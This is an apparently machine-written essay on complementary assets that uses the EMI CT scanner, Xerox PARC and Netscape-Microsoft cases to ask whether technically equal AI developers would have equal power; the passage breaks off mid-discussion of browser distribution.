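# Complementary assets and historical cases of equal technology without equal power

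## Complementary assets, and how EMI lost the CT scanner market

Complementary assets are what someone needs besides an invention to turn it into a result, such as factories, sales channels, repair staff, capital, and trained users. Economists use the idea to explain why inventors often lose out to companies that invented little themselves. It also bears on whether several AI developers with about equally good models will have about equal power.

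Rivals have technical parity when they can make devices or models of about the same quality. They have strategic parity when they have about the same ability to get what they want against opposition, whether in a market or between states. Test scores are some evidence of technical parity but much weaker evidence of strategic parity. Two companies with the same product lack strategic parity if only one can reach the customers, as do two countries with the same weapon if only one can build it in quantity.

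A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Compute means the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run models. Inference means running a trained model to do work. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone may download and run. A situation is multipolar when several actors hold comparable power and none can dominate. Whether close competition in model quality would produce a multipolar world depends on what else the AI developers own.

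### Teece's theory of who profits from an invention

The standard account of complementary assets comes from David Teece, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, who published it in 1986 and revised it the following year. The 1987 version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, begins with pioneers that lost. Royal Crown, a small drinks company, introduced the first canned cola and the first diet cola, and Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately. Bowmar introduced the pocket calculator and went out of business. Xerox developed ideas that Apple turned into the Macintosh. Other pioneers have kept their lead for decades, and Teece explains the difference with three factors.

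One ingredient is appropriability, meaning how well an inventor can stop others from copying. It depends partly on the law. Patents protect new chemicals and simple mechanical devices fairly well, but competitors can get around many patents at modest cost, and enforcing one in court is expensive. Appropriability also depends on the knowledge itself. A company can keep a trade secret only if it can sell the product without revealing how the product works, and know-how that people pass on by demonstration is harder to steal than know-how on paper. Teece thought tight protection was the exception. His example of it is the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and his example of weak protection is the simplex algorithm, a method for solving optimization problems that anyone who has read about it can use.

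The next ingredient is the dominant design, the version of a product that a market settles on. Early in an industry's life, competing products differ widely, and companies make them in small numbers on general-purpose equipment. Then one design wins, as the Model T did in cars and the DC-3 in aircraft, and competition shifts to price and scale. An inventor can lose its lead by committing to the wrong design. De Havilland had its Comet jet in commercial service about two years before Boeing introduced the 707, but it had gone into production with a flawed design and could not recover. Before the market settles, companies have little reason to build specialized factories or sales networks, because nobody knows what these will have to make or sell. Afterwards, companies rely on these assets to compete.

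The last factor is the complementary assets themselves, which Teece sorted by how closely they are tied to the invention. Generic assets need no tailoring. A factory can make a new running shoe on ordinary equipment, apart from the molds for the soles. With specialized assets the dependence runs one way, and with cospecialized assets it runs both ways. Mazda's rotary engine depended on specially equipped repair shops, and those shops depended on the engine. Container ships and container terminals also depended on each other. Containers depended on trucking more than trucking depended on containers, because trucks could switch between containers and flatbeds at low cost. Anyone can rent a generic asset, but a specialized one takes time and money that its builder cannot get back if the deal falls through, so few companies will own one and those that do can bargain hard.

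If an invention is hard to copy and the complementary asset is generic, the inventor wins without needing to own the asset. Universal Oil Products, for example, made its money by developing refining processes and licensing them to companies with refineries. If the asset is specialized, the inventor still usually wins, because protection from copying gives it time to build or acquire the asset without racing imitators. The inventor is in danger when someone else completely controls the asset. Teece thought this rarely happens without a government's help, as when a state closes its market and foreign inventors have to license to local firms.

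When an invention is easy to copy, who profits depends on whether the complementary assets are generic or specialized. If they are generic, more or less anyone can enter, and the inventor has no lasting advantage. Dow Chemical began making rigid polyurethane foam in the 1960s, and many small firms with lower costs quickly copied it. Low-cost producers gain in such cases, and so do buyers, whom Teece (1986) listed among the beneficiaries when inventors fail to profit. If the assets are specialized, the gains go to whoever owns them. Cardiac pacemakers were easy to imitate, so the companies with the best access to specialized marketing won. In the extreme case, where incumbents have an airtight monopoly over the asset and the inventor cannot prevent copying, all of the profit could go to the incumbents, and an inventor who makes every decision correctly may still lose. IBM was on the winning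 side with its PC, which had an ordinary architecture and standard parts but succeeded because of IBM's name, its access to shops and the software that outside companies wrote for it.

Teece also concluded that as a technology gap closes, competition shifts to the cospecialized assets. On this view, other differences between companies matter most when their technology is equal. He quoted Gordon Moore, then chief executive of Intel, who said that it was hard to tell which of the top ten semiconductor companies was ahead at any time, and that Intel therefore had to be close to the Japanese in manufacturing.

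In the 1987 version, Teece also applied his argument about companies to nations, to explain why a country that leads in science and technology might fail to capture the benefits. RCA was primarily responsible for color television, yet American manufacturers did not get the largest part of the profits, in part because RCA and its American licensees were not competitive at making the sets. Teece warned against assuming that the United States could design products while Japan, Korea, Taiwan or Mexico manufactured them. He concluded that an innovating nation has to maintain its complementary assets unless it has ironclad protection for its inventions. A related concept is diffusion capacity, a country's ability to spread a technology through its economy, as distinct from its ability to invent. Teece was writing about income, and his theory may or may not explain power as well.

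In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) acknowledged that his original model dealt with a single, self-contained product that was already commercially viable, which many technologies are not. Teece classed AI as an enabling technology, one that keeps improving and makes it easier to invent other things, and argued that pioneers of such technologies typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create because so much of it spills over to others. In the 2010s, when Teece was writing, deep learning software was often free for anyone to use, so a company that wanted to profit from it needed large amounts of good training data and a distinct product or service. A developer that sells access to a model and keeps the parameters secret has more protection than one that builds on open-source code, though how much more depends on how quickly rivals can train something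 similar.

### A bargaining example

A made-up example helps show why ownership of the asset and ease of copying have to be considered together. Suppose an invention earns 100 after costs when combined with an asset such as a sales network, and nothing without the asset. Suppose also that the inventor and the asset's owner each insist on at least what they could earn by walking away, and split the rest equally.

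In the first case, there is a single asset owner and copying is impossible. Neither side gets anything if it walks away, so they divide the whole 100 and take 50 each.

Now let the owner make a copy that is slightly worse than the original and brings in 90. The owner can walk away with 90 and will not accept less. All that the inventor can add is the difference between the original and the copy, which is 10. Split equally, that gives the inventor 5 and the owner 95. More generally, if the copy is worth *c*, then

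inventor's share = (100 − *c*) / 2

and the share falls to zero as the copy becomes as good as the original, which is to say as the two sides reach technical parity. The sales network has not changed hands or improved. It was worth 50 to its owner when the invention was scarce, and it is worth 95 now. (The equal split is an assumption, and bargaining does not have to work that way. If the owner's copy merely sets a minimum on what the owner will accept, the inventor gets 10 instead of 5, which is not much consolation.)

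When there are many asset owners and nobody copies the invention, the inventor can make the owners compete for the deal. An owner who asks for 20 loses to one who asks for 10, who loses to one who asks for 2, so the inventor keeps nearly 100.

In the remaining case, there are many owners and copying is easy. Suppose that the 100 is the most customers would pay above cost for the original, and that they would pay 90 above cost for a copy. Every owner can sell copies, and they undercut each other until the price is close to cost. The inventor can then charge at most 10 extra for the better original, or nothing extra if the copies are just as good. Customers therefore get most of the value, rather than the inventor or the owners.

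### EMI and the CT scanner

Teece's main example of an inventor that lost its market is EMI, a British music and electronics company. EMI developed the computed tomography (CT) scanner, which passes X-rays through the body from many angles and uses a computer to reconstruct a cross-section. Unlike an ordinary X-ray, the image doesn't show organs and bones on top of each other, and it is detailed enough to show a brain tumor. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at EMI's research laboratory, began work on the idea in 1967, and a London hospital scanned the first live patient on October 1, 1971. *How CT happened* (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, 2021), a history by three people who worked on CT in its early years, puts the cost up to that point at £69,000.

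Going into business would cost a good deal more, and EMI's managers disagreed about whether to do it. *EMI and the CT Scanner (A)* (Bartlett, 1983), a Harvard Business School teaching case, describes the dispute as it stood in early 1972. The managers were arguing about complementary assets more than a decade before Teece's article. The skeptics pointed out that medical products made up less than 0.5 percent of EMI's sales, that its electronics factories usually made small runs of defense equipment on cost-plus contracts, and that it had no working knowledge of the North American market, where most of the demand would be. The head of the research laboratory, one of the scanner's first sponsors, warned that potential competitors had considerably greater technical capabilities and resources.

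John Powell, EMI's technical director, wanted £6 million for manufacturing, about half of what the company could invest in the coming year. He expected patents and Hounsfield's expertise to give EMI three or four years, and perhaps many more, to establish itself. He rejected licensing, which he called "selling our birthright", partly because the big X-ray companies might not push a product that would reduce sales of their own equipment. To move quickly, he planned to buy most of the scanner's parts from outside suppliers, and these parts would make up 75 to 80 percent of the manufacturing cost. This saved money, but it also meant a competitor could buy many of the same kinds of parts.

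EMI went ahead, and at first Powell seemed to be right. At a Chicago radiology meeting in December 1972, the company took several orders, each with a nonrefundable deposit of $100,000. The first American scanners went to the Mayo Clinic and Massachusetts General Hospital in 1973. *Playing leap-frog with Elephants* (Mitchell, 1991), a case study that draws on interviews with employees of EMI and its competitors, gives the figures for what followed in the United States. Technicare made nuclear imaging equipment, and Pfizer is the drug company.

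| Year | US sales of CT scanners ($ million) | EMI's share (%) | Technicare's share (%) | Pfizer's share (%) | General Electric's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 7 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 1974 | 20 | 98 | – | – | – |
| 1975 | 80 | 71 | 11 | 13 | 1 |
| 1976 | 160 | 37 | 46 | 8 | 3 |
| 1977 | 360 | 41 | 20 | 8 | 17 |

The market was growing so fast that EMI's falling share did not feel like failure. If the market shares are shares of revenue, EMI's American sales rose from about $20 million in 1974 to nearly $150 million in 1977. Medical electronics brought in almost a fifth of EMI's pre-tax income in 1976. But Technicare retook the lead in 1978, General Electric (GE) soon overtook Technicare, and by then EMI was in trouble. In October 1979 Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention. That year EMI merged with Thorn, another British company, which sold the scanner business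 in 1980. By Teece's count, EMI had lost market leadership within six years of its American launch and had left the business by the eighth year.

GE invented nothing essential to the CT scanner, at least at the start, but it had an established position in hospitals. It had sold X-ray machines since 1896 and by 1977 had the largest direct distribution system in American radiology. At the end of 1974, EMI had almost all of the American market for CT scanners, but its sales and service operation there consisted of five people and cost about $250,000 a year. Tilly and Handel (1998), in *The Diagnostic Imaging Equipment Industry*, put worldwide imaging sales that year at $90 million for GE and $15 million for EMI, or 22.5 percent and 3.8 percent of the industry. Their figure for the whole world's imaging sales is lower than Mitchell's figure for the United States alone, so the ratio is more reliable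 than the amounts.

A sales and service network matters more for scanners than for most products. Hospitals had to train people to use a complicated new machine, and it was expensive to have a scanner sit idle. Independent repair firms did not know enough about such new equipment to service it well. Mitchell reported that manufacturers often made more profit on service contracts than on sales. Neurosurgeons were the first doctors to find a use for CT, but radiologists soon took over the machines, and they had bought from the same X-ray companies for decades, so a hospital might be a "GE shop". By the end of 1977 several of the newer manufacturers had already quit, leaving hospitals with scanners that did not work well and that nobody could fix. Buyers had become warier of newcomers in general.

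Outside Britain and the United States, EMI sold through established X-ray companies instead of building its own network. In Japan it also licensed its distributor, Toshiba, to manufacture the scanner. By early 1978 Toshiba was developing its own scanner based on the licensed design. Teece warned of this risk in partnerships, where an inventor who contracts for a critical capability may end up training a competitor.

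Most competitors ignored the patents on which Powell had relied, hoping that courts would find them invalid or that EMI would settle. EMI sued several companies in the late 1970s and was still in court with one of them, Picker, in June 1983, when a federal judge issued an opinion (Weinfeld (1983), in *EMI Ltd. v. Picker Intern., Inc*). Appropriability was too weak to keep competitors out of the market, but the patents did eventually earn money. Thorn EMI kept them when it sold the business and later licensed them to every CT manufacturer, earning what Schulz and colleagues put at "many tens of millions of pounds". That was a large sum relative to Hounsfield's research budget, but not relative to a market in which Americans alone had spent $360 million in 1977.

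### Other explanations for EMI's defeat

The story so far fits Teece's theory, perhaps too neatly. At least three other things went wrong for EMI, and each could explain some or all of its failure in the CT scanner market.

The American government tried to limit how many CT scanners hospitals bought. Hospitals needed a "certificate of need" for large purchases, and in 1978 new federal guidelines for scanners caused sales to fall in the United States, which accounted for two-thirds of the world market. Some manufacturers had already started selling scanners in modules at $149,000 each, because the threshold for review was usually about $150,000. The 1978 guidelines surely hurt EMI, but they came too late to explain its loss of market share. By then, EMI's share had fallen from 98 percent in 1974 to 37 percent in 1976, while American sales grew eightfold.

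The limits explain why EMI left better than they explain why it fell behind. They applied to everyone, yet GE and Siemens came out of the slump with larger shares. A company with a full line of X-ray equipment and a steady income from servicing it can survive a bad year or two. Technicare, which had been beating EMI, sold itself to Johnson & Johnson in 1978 to get through the same downturn.

There is also plenty of evidence of bad management. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* reported that while American competitors moved in, EMI was buying the Blackpool Tower and a restaurant chain, and that its medical side had no full-time boss for some time. *Development of the EMI 7070 and Beyond*, from the Japanese imaging industry's association, JIRA, is more detailed and more damning. JIRA credits it to John F. Moore and BIR, a firm founded by former EMI engineers who had worked at the company's American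 plant in Northbrook, near Chicago. They wanted to build a faster scanner, but London would not share the mathematics that EMI's own machines used to reconstruct images, so one of them reverse-engineered it. London then insisted on British components that arrived late and over budget, started a rival project, fired the president of the American subsidiary and came close to canceling the new scanner. The scanner survived but was nine months late. This account comes from one side of the quarrel, and London might have told it differently. But Mitchell also described British and American teams competing for resources, so the duplication of effort is not in doubt.

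Some of these errors are hard to separate from the missing assets. EMI's managers in London underrated speed partly because they were used to British hospitals, which had little money and were likely to prefer a cheaper machine. American hospitals could pass the cost on to insurers and wanted the faster one. A company with a long history of selling to American radiologists would have known this. But EMI's American staff did know it and said so, and their superiors overruled them, a problem that a sales network would not have fixed.

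The most serious challenge to the complementary-assets explanation is that EMI fell behind technically. Its first scanner took five minutes per scan. By 1976 its CT5005 body scanner took about 20 seconds, plus another 200 to process each slice, according to the Science Museum Group's *Body scanner, model CT5005, by EMI Medical Ltd*. GE's competing machine could scan in 4.8 seconds, though operators nearly always ran it at 9.6. Speed matters because patients move and breathe, which blurs the picture. At first EMI could claim better images, because GE's design produced false rings that hid real differences in tissue. Many people thought the rings couldn't be eliminated, but Walter Robb, who ran GE's medical business, bet that his engineers could do it, and they did, with better detectors and software. If GE had the better machine from about 1977 as well as the network, EMI's defeat is weak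 evidence that firms with equal technology can have unequal power.

EMI did catch up with its new 7070 scanner, developed by the Northbrook team and first delivered in March 1979. It scanned in three seconds and, according to JIRA, was both faster and more accurate than GE's latest model. Hospitals ordered more than 80 within a year. EMI still lost to GE, which discounted heavily and already supplied many of the same hospitals with X-ray equipment. To compete, EMI would have had to spend more on marketing and accept lower prices, at a time when its music income had dropped and its development costs had more than doubled. Thorn wanted to be rid of the business but could not find a buyer for the 7070. It turned away about 20 of the orders and offered to pay the other hospitals' costs of reapplying for government approval if they would cancel. A GE sales team was ready to take over the business.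 Most of the hospitals refused and insisted on the scanner they had ordered, and EMI eventually shipped 43.

EMI's technology was at least as good as its competitors', but that did not save the company. The service network is hard to blame for this last stage, because dozens of hospitals preferred a scanner from a company that was trying to leave the industry. By 1979 EMI lacked money and a patient parent company. Capital is also a complementary asset, so Teece's theory can account for this. But if whatever the loser lacked counts as a complementary asset, no defeat could be evidence against the theory.

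A fairer test is to pick the asset in advance and look at every company that entered the market. Data from Schulz and colleagues make this possible. They counted 20 companies that sold CT scanners in the first decade and sorted them by their previous business. Eight already had traditional medical imaging businesses. The other 12 came from electronics, nuclear medicine or pharmaceuticals, or were startups. By the end of 1986, all eight imaging companies were still selling scanners, while 11 of the other 12 had left the market. The one that remained, Imatron, had a niche in heart scanning.

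The outsiders failed because they seem to have lacked one thing the eight survivors shared, an established business selling X-ray equipment to radiologists. It is hard to see any other difference that held across both groups. The outsiders had ideas, and some had money, including Pfizer and Searle, which were large drug companies. American Science & Engineering built the first scanner with a fixed ring of detectors, a design that avoided GE's ring problem from the outset, and delivered five. Varian had the first three-second scanner, delivered 45, and sold its CT business to GE.

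GE did much better than the other companies that had a sales network. Picker had about 20 percent of the American X-ray market in the early 1970s, against GE's 30, and Philips and Siemens were bigger than GE worldwide. Yet in 1977 each of the three had about 1 percent of American CT sales, while GE had 17. They had entered the American CT market later, and GE was the first to solve the ring problem. The sales network seems to have determined which companies could stay in the business, but engineering and timing had a lot to do with which of them led it.

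## Xerox PARC and the personal computer

EMI lost to companies that could already sell scanners to hospitals and keep them running. Xerox, the American copier company, was much better equipped. In the 1970s it had money, factories and a large sales and service organization. Its researchers in California built most of what people now think of as a personal computer, but Xerox won very little of the personal computer business.

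### What the laboratory built

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. It had just bought a computer manufacturer, Scientific Data Systems, for about a billion dollars, and Xerox's head of research wanted a laboratory to go with the new business. The manufacturer did badly and Xerox closed it in 1975, so Xerox had left the computer business by the time PARC had something to sell.

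PARC's best-known machine was the Alto. Two engineers started building it in November 1972 and had it running by April 1973, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985). Most computer users at the time shared a large machine and saw only lines of text. Each Alto served one person, and its screen could show pictures and different typefaces. Users pointed with a mouse, which Doug Engelbart had invented elsewhere in the 1960s. From 1973, they could also open several overlapping windows.

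Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs, also at PARC, developed Ethernet, which links computers by a shared cable. A computer waits until the cable is clear and then sends its message. If two messages collide, each sender waits for a random interval and tries again. Gary Starkweather, who invented the laser printer, had the idea at a Xerox laboratory in New York State and moved to PARC in 1971 because his managers weren't interested. He used a laser to write a page directly onto the drum of a copier.

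The laser printer became a large business for Xerox. Ethernet became a standard that mostly benefited other companies. Steve Jobs of Apple toured PARC in 1979, and Apple later used a graphical interface similar to PARC's in its Lisa and Macintosh computers.

Xerox never sold the Alto. In August 1976 it turned down PARC's proposal for a version that could be mass-produced. About 200 Altos were in daily use by the end of that year, and the company eventually built thousands and gave many away. The Computer History Museum's *Xerox Alto* puts the cost of the first one at $12,000 and suggests that a commercial version might have sold for $40,000.

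The Star, introduced in April 1981, was Xerox's real attempt at a product. It had icons, a mouse, a large screen and an Ethernet connection. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) gives its price as $16,995, while other sources give $16,595. Hardly anyone could make good use of one Star alone, and a system for three people, with the network and a shared printer, cost more than $100,000. By February 1984 Xerox was cutting the price of one model, which The Wall Street Journal's *Xerox Corp. Unveils 2 Star System Models; Cuts Price on Another* (1984) called "slow-selling", from $15,055 to $9,995. Apple had just introduced the Macintosh at $2,495, according to Club386's *Happy 45th birthday, Xerox Star*.

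Nobody seems sure how many Stars Xerox sold. Danish (1984) guessed fewer than 10,000 by then, in *A Tribute to Apple's STAR Marketing*, an article for a Macintosh club's newsletter. Westport Tech Museum's *Today in Computer History* gives a total of about 25,000. IBM introduced its PC in August 1981, less than four months after the Star, and Teece reported that IBM had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984. Even using the higher estimate for the Star, that is about 20 PCs for every Star.

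### A sales force for copiers

Xerox's sales and service organization was good at placing large copiers in large offices and keeping them busy. This approach dated from 1959, when Xerox was still a small company called Haloid. Its new copier, the Model 914, cost about $2,000 to make, while typical office copying machines sold for $300. Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined to market it, so Haloid leased the machine for $95 a month, including service, and charged 4 cents for each copy beyond 2,000 a month.

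Customers turned out to make about 2,000 copies a day on each machine, or 40,000 in a month of 20 working days. That would bring in $1,615 a month and repay the cost of making the machine in less than two months. Haloid's revenues grew from $30 million when it launched the 914 to $2.5 billion by 1972, when it was called Xerox.

The rest of the company developed around this meter. Engineers worked on faster machines, because a slow copier earned less. Salespeople called on corporations and government offices, and technicians kept the copiers running. Xerox made nearly everything itself, including paper.

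A personal computer has no meter, so its maker has to profit from the sale, and a cheap computer doesn't bring in much profit to pay for a salesperson's visit. Suppose winning an order takes $3,000 worth of a salesperson's time. That is a small part of the price of a $100,000 system, but more than the whole price of a Macintosh. Cheap computers had to be sold in shops, where customers came to the seller and one clerk could serve many of them. Xerox's sales network did not reach the small businesses and individuals who would buy one machine at a time. Salon's *The king of computer labs* (1999), a review of Michael Hiltzik's history of PARC, describes a company of 125,000 people devoted to leasing copiers, most of whose sales force could not have learned to sell personal computers without great expense.

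Software was the other difficulty. A copier is complete when it arrives, but a computer becomes more useful as other people write programs for it. Xerox sold the Star as a closed system that ran only Xerox's own programs. At first these did not include a spreadsheet, one of the main reasons businesses bought personal computers. Danish thought it especially perverse to exclude other people's programs because the graphical interface made new ones so easy to learn. Owners might have bought programs they would use only occasionally, if anyone had been allowed to write them.

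An asset is mismatched when it works well for its owner's existing product but badly for the new one. Teece's categories allow for this. Xerox's sales network was a specialized asset, but it was specialized to copiers. Listing what a company owns would miss the problem, since a large sales force would count as a strength.

A mismatched asset can also do harm if its owner chooses products to suit it. Xerox marketed the Star to the kind of customer it already had, and as late as November 1984 its representatives told Danish that they were interested only in the Fortune 500. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that success with copiers led Xerox's managers to look for complete systems to sell through the company's own salespeople, and that they tended to overlook other ways to make money from a new technology.

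The Star's leaders, David Liddle and Don Massaro, controlled its dedicated sales force at first and left in 1982 when Xerox decided to take it away from them, according to the Computer History Museum's *Liddle, David oral history*. That sales force still had to persuade large companies to buy an expensive system that worked with nothing else they owned, so the Star's difficulties can't be blamed only on copier salesmen who didn't understand computers.

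### The companies that left

Many PARC researchers started their own companies, which show what similar technology could do outside Xerox's organization. Chesbrough identified 35 companies that took technology out of Xerox's research centers over about 20 years, beginning in 1979. He and Rosenbloom later wrote about six of them, chosen for their varied approaches and outcomes.

| Company | Product | How it ended up selling | Outcome |
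|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com | Ethernet cards for PCs | Independent resellers | Worth about $17 billion in June 2000 |
| Adobe | PostScript, software that describes pages to printers | Licenses to makers of computers and printers | Worth more than $15 billion in June 2000 |
| SynOptics | Faster networks over IBM wiring that customers already had | Resellers | Successful |
| Documentum | Software for managing documents | Xerox's sales force, then also its own channels | Worth $323 million after its first day of trading in 1996 |
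| Metaphor | Systems for searching company databases | Complete systems through its own sales force | Sold to IBM in 1991 for less than investors had put in |
| LiveWorks | Electronic whiteboards | Complete systems, partly through Xerox's sales force | Closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars |

Xerox was worth about $13 billion in June 2000, less than either 3Com or Adobe. The comparison somewhat favors the spin-offs, because technology shares had peaked only a few months earlier. It also doesn't show that Xerox could have gained the spin-offs' value by keeping the technology.

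The founders of 3Com, Adobe and SynOptics all began with plans that resembled Xerox's. Metcalfe left in January 1979 to start 3Com, and Xerox let him use its four Ethernet patents for a single payment of $1,000. Xerox had reason to do this because it wanted Digital Equipment Corporation, a leading computer maker, to adopt Ethernet so that Xerox's printers and workstations could connect to Digital's machines, and Metcalfe was helping to arrange that. He expected to sell through his own sales force, as most of the industry did. But he and his wife had compiled a directory of independent companies that sold local networks, and sold hundreds of copies at $125 each. From this work he knew that these companies could sell his products for him.

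Before founding Adobe, John Warnock and Charles Geschke spent more than a year trying to persuade Xerox to make its page-description software an open standard. Robert Adams, who ran Xerox's printing division, could not see how the company would make money by giving it away. Warnock and Geschke left and planned to sell a complete publishing system with their own hardware. Steve Jobs told them that Apple wanted only the software. They refused at first, then agreed to license the software, PostScript, which later changed the typesetting industry. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom concede that Adams may have been right about Xerox, which might never have profited from an open standard. Adobe was able to profit from one because Apple and Hewlett-Packard made the machines and found the customers.

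Metaphor, which Liddle and Massaro started after leaving Xerox, came closest to repeating the Star's approach outside the company. It too sold a complete system of proprietary hardware and software. Liddle told Chesbrough and Rosenbloom that he and Massaro had no choice, since there were no standards to build on and no shop could have sold such a product. That may be true of Metaphor, though Adobe also started without standards or an obvious way to distribute its product.

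Two of the companies used Xerox's own sales force. LiveWorks tried to sell its whiteboards that way and failed, but Documentum did well. Its software helped large organizations keep track of huge numbers of documents, such as reports on drug trials, and ran on computers they already had. These were the kind of customers Xerox usually served, with the kind of problem it usually handled. Documentum's success suggests that the sales force wasn't simply bad at selling computer products.

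Six companies are weak evidence, especially when the researchers knew how each one had turned out. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom warn against calling a business model good because the company succeeded and then using the model to explain the success. They also mention that some spin-offs tried new models and failed. Chesbrough (2003) studied all 35 spin-offs in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*. Those with a larger share of venture capital investors on their boards tended to do better financially, and those with a Xerox insider as chief executive tended to do worse. He concluded from interviews that Xerox's practices kept its spin-offs looking for opportunities close to its existing business, while outside investors let them search more widely. The correlations fit the idea of mismatched assets, but venture capitalists may also have picked the most promising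 companies.

### The case for Xerox

Hiltzik's history judges Xerox less harshly than the usual account, in which the company wasted PARC's inventions, and the laser printer is the best evidence for his view. Xerox introduced its first commercial model, the 9700, in 1977, and it printed 120 pages a minute. Computer History Museum's *Laser Printers* credits Starkweather's invention with earning Xerox billions of dollars, although IBM and Canon soon had competing products. According to IEEE Spectrum, profits from the laser printer repaid the whole investment in PARC's first decade "with interest".

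A rough calculation supports this. PARC employed about 350 people in 1985. If each cost $100,000 a year, including equipment, ten years at that size would have cost $350 million. That is a guess, and probably too high for the 1970s, when wages were lower and PARC was smaller for much of the time. If the billions were profit, the printer paid for the laboratory several times over, but if they were sales, it may only have covered the cost. Salon's figure of "several orders of magnitude" is hard to believe either way, since even two would mean a hundredfold return.

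The Star may also have come too early to succeed under any management. Its designers needed hardware as powerful as a minicomputer, a machine that a whole department might share, and in 1981 nobody could make that cheaply. An analyst quoted by The Wall Street Journal said it had been clear from the start that Xerox would have to redo the hardware and software and that the price was too high. Apple also had trouble with the Lisa, an expensive computer with a similar interface that it introduced before the Macintosh. Danish thought that copying Xerox's approach to marketing had brought Apple close to disaster. Making a graphical computer cheap was itself a technical achievement, and by 1984 Apple was ahead of Xerox at it.

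MIT Technology Review's *Unbottled Lightning* (1999), another review of Hiltzik's book, lists other problems at Xerox: the expiry of a key copier patent, unexpectedly strong competition from IBM and Japanese companies, and the failed purchase of Scientific Data Systems. An executive who put the copier business first in those years was protecting nearly all of the company's income. Apple had much less to lose, so it could stake the whole company on one product.

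Xerox was able and willing to spend heavily on a computer, but it spent the money on the Star, which suited its existing customers. *A Retrospective on the Development of Star (1982)* reports that the software alone took 93 work-years over three and a half years.

### Mismatched assets or poor management

The laser printer is a useful comparison with the personal computer because both came from the same Xerox laboratory in the same decade. Xerox's managers handled the printer badly for years. In 1972 a government laboratory asked for bids on five laser printers, and an executive refused to bid because Xerox might lose $150,000 over the life of the contract. Two years later the head of research thought a product committee was about to choose a rival technology, so he commandeered a plane and flew two executives to California overnight to see the laser printer working. Xerox then insisted on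 building it on a new series of copiers, which delayed it until 1977.

The Xerox 9700 laser printer made a fortune despite poor management. It was in large part a copier, and customers who printed at high volume needed the toner, repairs and reliability that Xerox already knew how to provide. Xerox took much the same approach with the Star workstation and failed. Since both products were poorly managed, the contrast is good evidence that the fit between product and assets mattered. It isn't conclusive, because the 9700 also had a ready market. Companies with large computers already needed to print, while Xerox had to create demand for the Star, which was very expensive.

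IBM is a harder case for the mismatch explanation. It too was used to selling expensive, proprietary systems to large organizations through its own salespeople. Apart from its name, IBM's existing assets suited a cheap computer nearly as poorly as Xerox's did, but its managers worked around them by having shops sell the PC and outside programmers write software for it.

Xerox lacked dealers and outside programmers, but it had the money to find them. Their absence explains why selling the Star like a copier did not work, but Xerox's managers are to blame for continuing to sell it that way. The expense of the technology is a good excuse for 1981 but a weaker one for later years. By 1984 Apple was selling a graphical computer for a quarter of the Star's reduced price, and Xerox still had no plans to make one for anyone but large companies.

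## Netscape and Microsoft in the browser market, 1995 to 1999

Between 1995 and 1999, Microsoft took the browser market from Netscape, a startup that had led it by a wide margin. Microsoft's distribution network suited a web browser very well because its Windows operating system ran most of the world's PCs, whereas Xerox's sales force had not suited its new computer. Enough data on browsers exists to estimate how much of Microsoft's gain came from distribution and how much from a better product.

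Netscape released its browser, Navigator, in December 1994, and it soon had far more users than any other browser. Microsoft worried that Navigator would weaken the position of Windows. Customers wanted Windows because most programs ran on it, and developers wrote for Windows because most customers had it. Navigator worked on more than 15 operating systems and could run simple programs itself. If developers began writing for Navigator instead, customers would have less reason to care which operating system they had. Microsoft therefore wanted people to use its own browser, even if that browser never earned any money.

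Most of the evidence comes from an antitrust case that the U.S. government and a group of states brought against Microsoft in 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued his *Findings of Fact* in 1999.

### How the browsers compared

The first version of Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, came out in July 1995 and was clearly worse than Navigator. Microsoft later spent more than $100 million a year on development, and its team grew from five or six people to more than a thousand. Some reviewers rated version 3, released in August 1996, as highly as Navigator. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, judged that Internet Explorer had matched Navigator in quality while it still had only 18 percent of the market. After version 4 appeared in late 1997, about as many reviewers preferred Internet Explorer as preferred Navigator.

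Microsoft's browser was technically equal to Netscape's from about late 1996. Microsoft had needed little more than a year to catch up, so Netscape's technology was easy to imitate (weak appropriability).

Jackson's chapter on market share, as published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2006), relies mainly on estimates that Microsoft's own executives used and on data from AdKnowledge, a company that delivered advertisements to websites and recorded which browser displayed each one.

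| Date | Navigator's share of use (%) | Internet Explorer's share of use (%) | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | over 80 | about 5 | Microsoft |
| January 1997 | 77 | 20 | AdKnowledge |
| November 1997 | 55 | 36 | Microsoft |
| August 1998 | 48 | 49 | AdKnowledge |

AdKnowledge's *Browser Market Share Shifts to Microsoft* announced in November 1998 that Internet Explorer was ahead. Another research firm, IDC, still had Netscape leading in the United States in mid-1998, according to Internet News' *Netscape Leading, But Losing Shares in U.S. Browser Market* (1998). But IDC counted the online service AOL separately, and most AOL subscribers were using Internet Explorer by then. In January 1996, companies with an official browser policy overwhelmingly chose Netscape Navigator. By October 1999, they favored Internet Explorer by 69 to 31, according to Computerworld's *Zona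 calls end to browser war, says Microsoft wins*.

### Windows, the computer makers and AOL

Downloading a browser over a telephone line was slow, and beginners found it intimidating. Companies also mailed out free discs, but people used fewer than 2 percent of them as intended. Most people got their browser with a new PC or with their internet subscription. Microsoft already had a strong hold on the first channel and gained access to the second by bargaining.

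From July 1995, Internet Explorer came with every copy of Windows that computer makers installed, except for a few months in late 1997 when they could leave it out. They could always add Navigator, but they paid for customer support, and three calls from one buyer could wipe out the profit on a PC. A second browser would confuse beginners and lead to more calls. Since computer makers could not remove Internet Explorer, leaving Navigator out was the cheapest option.

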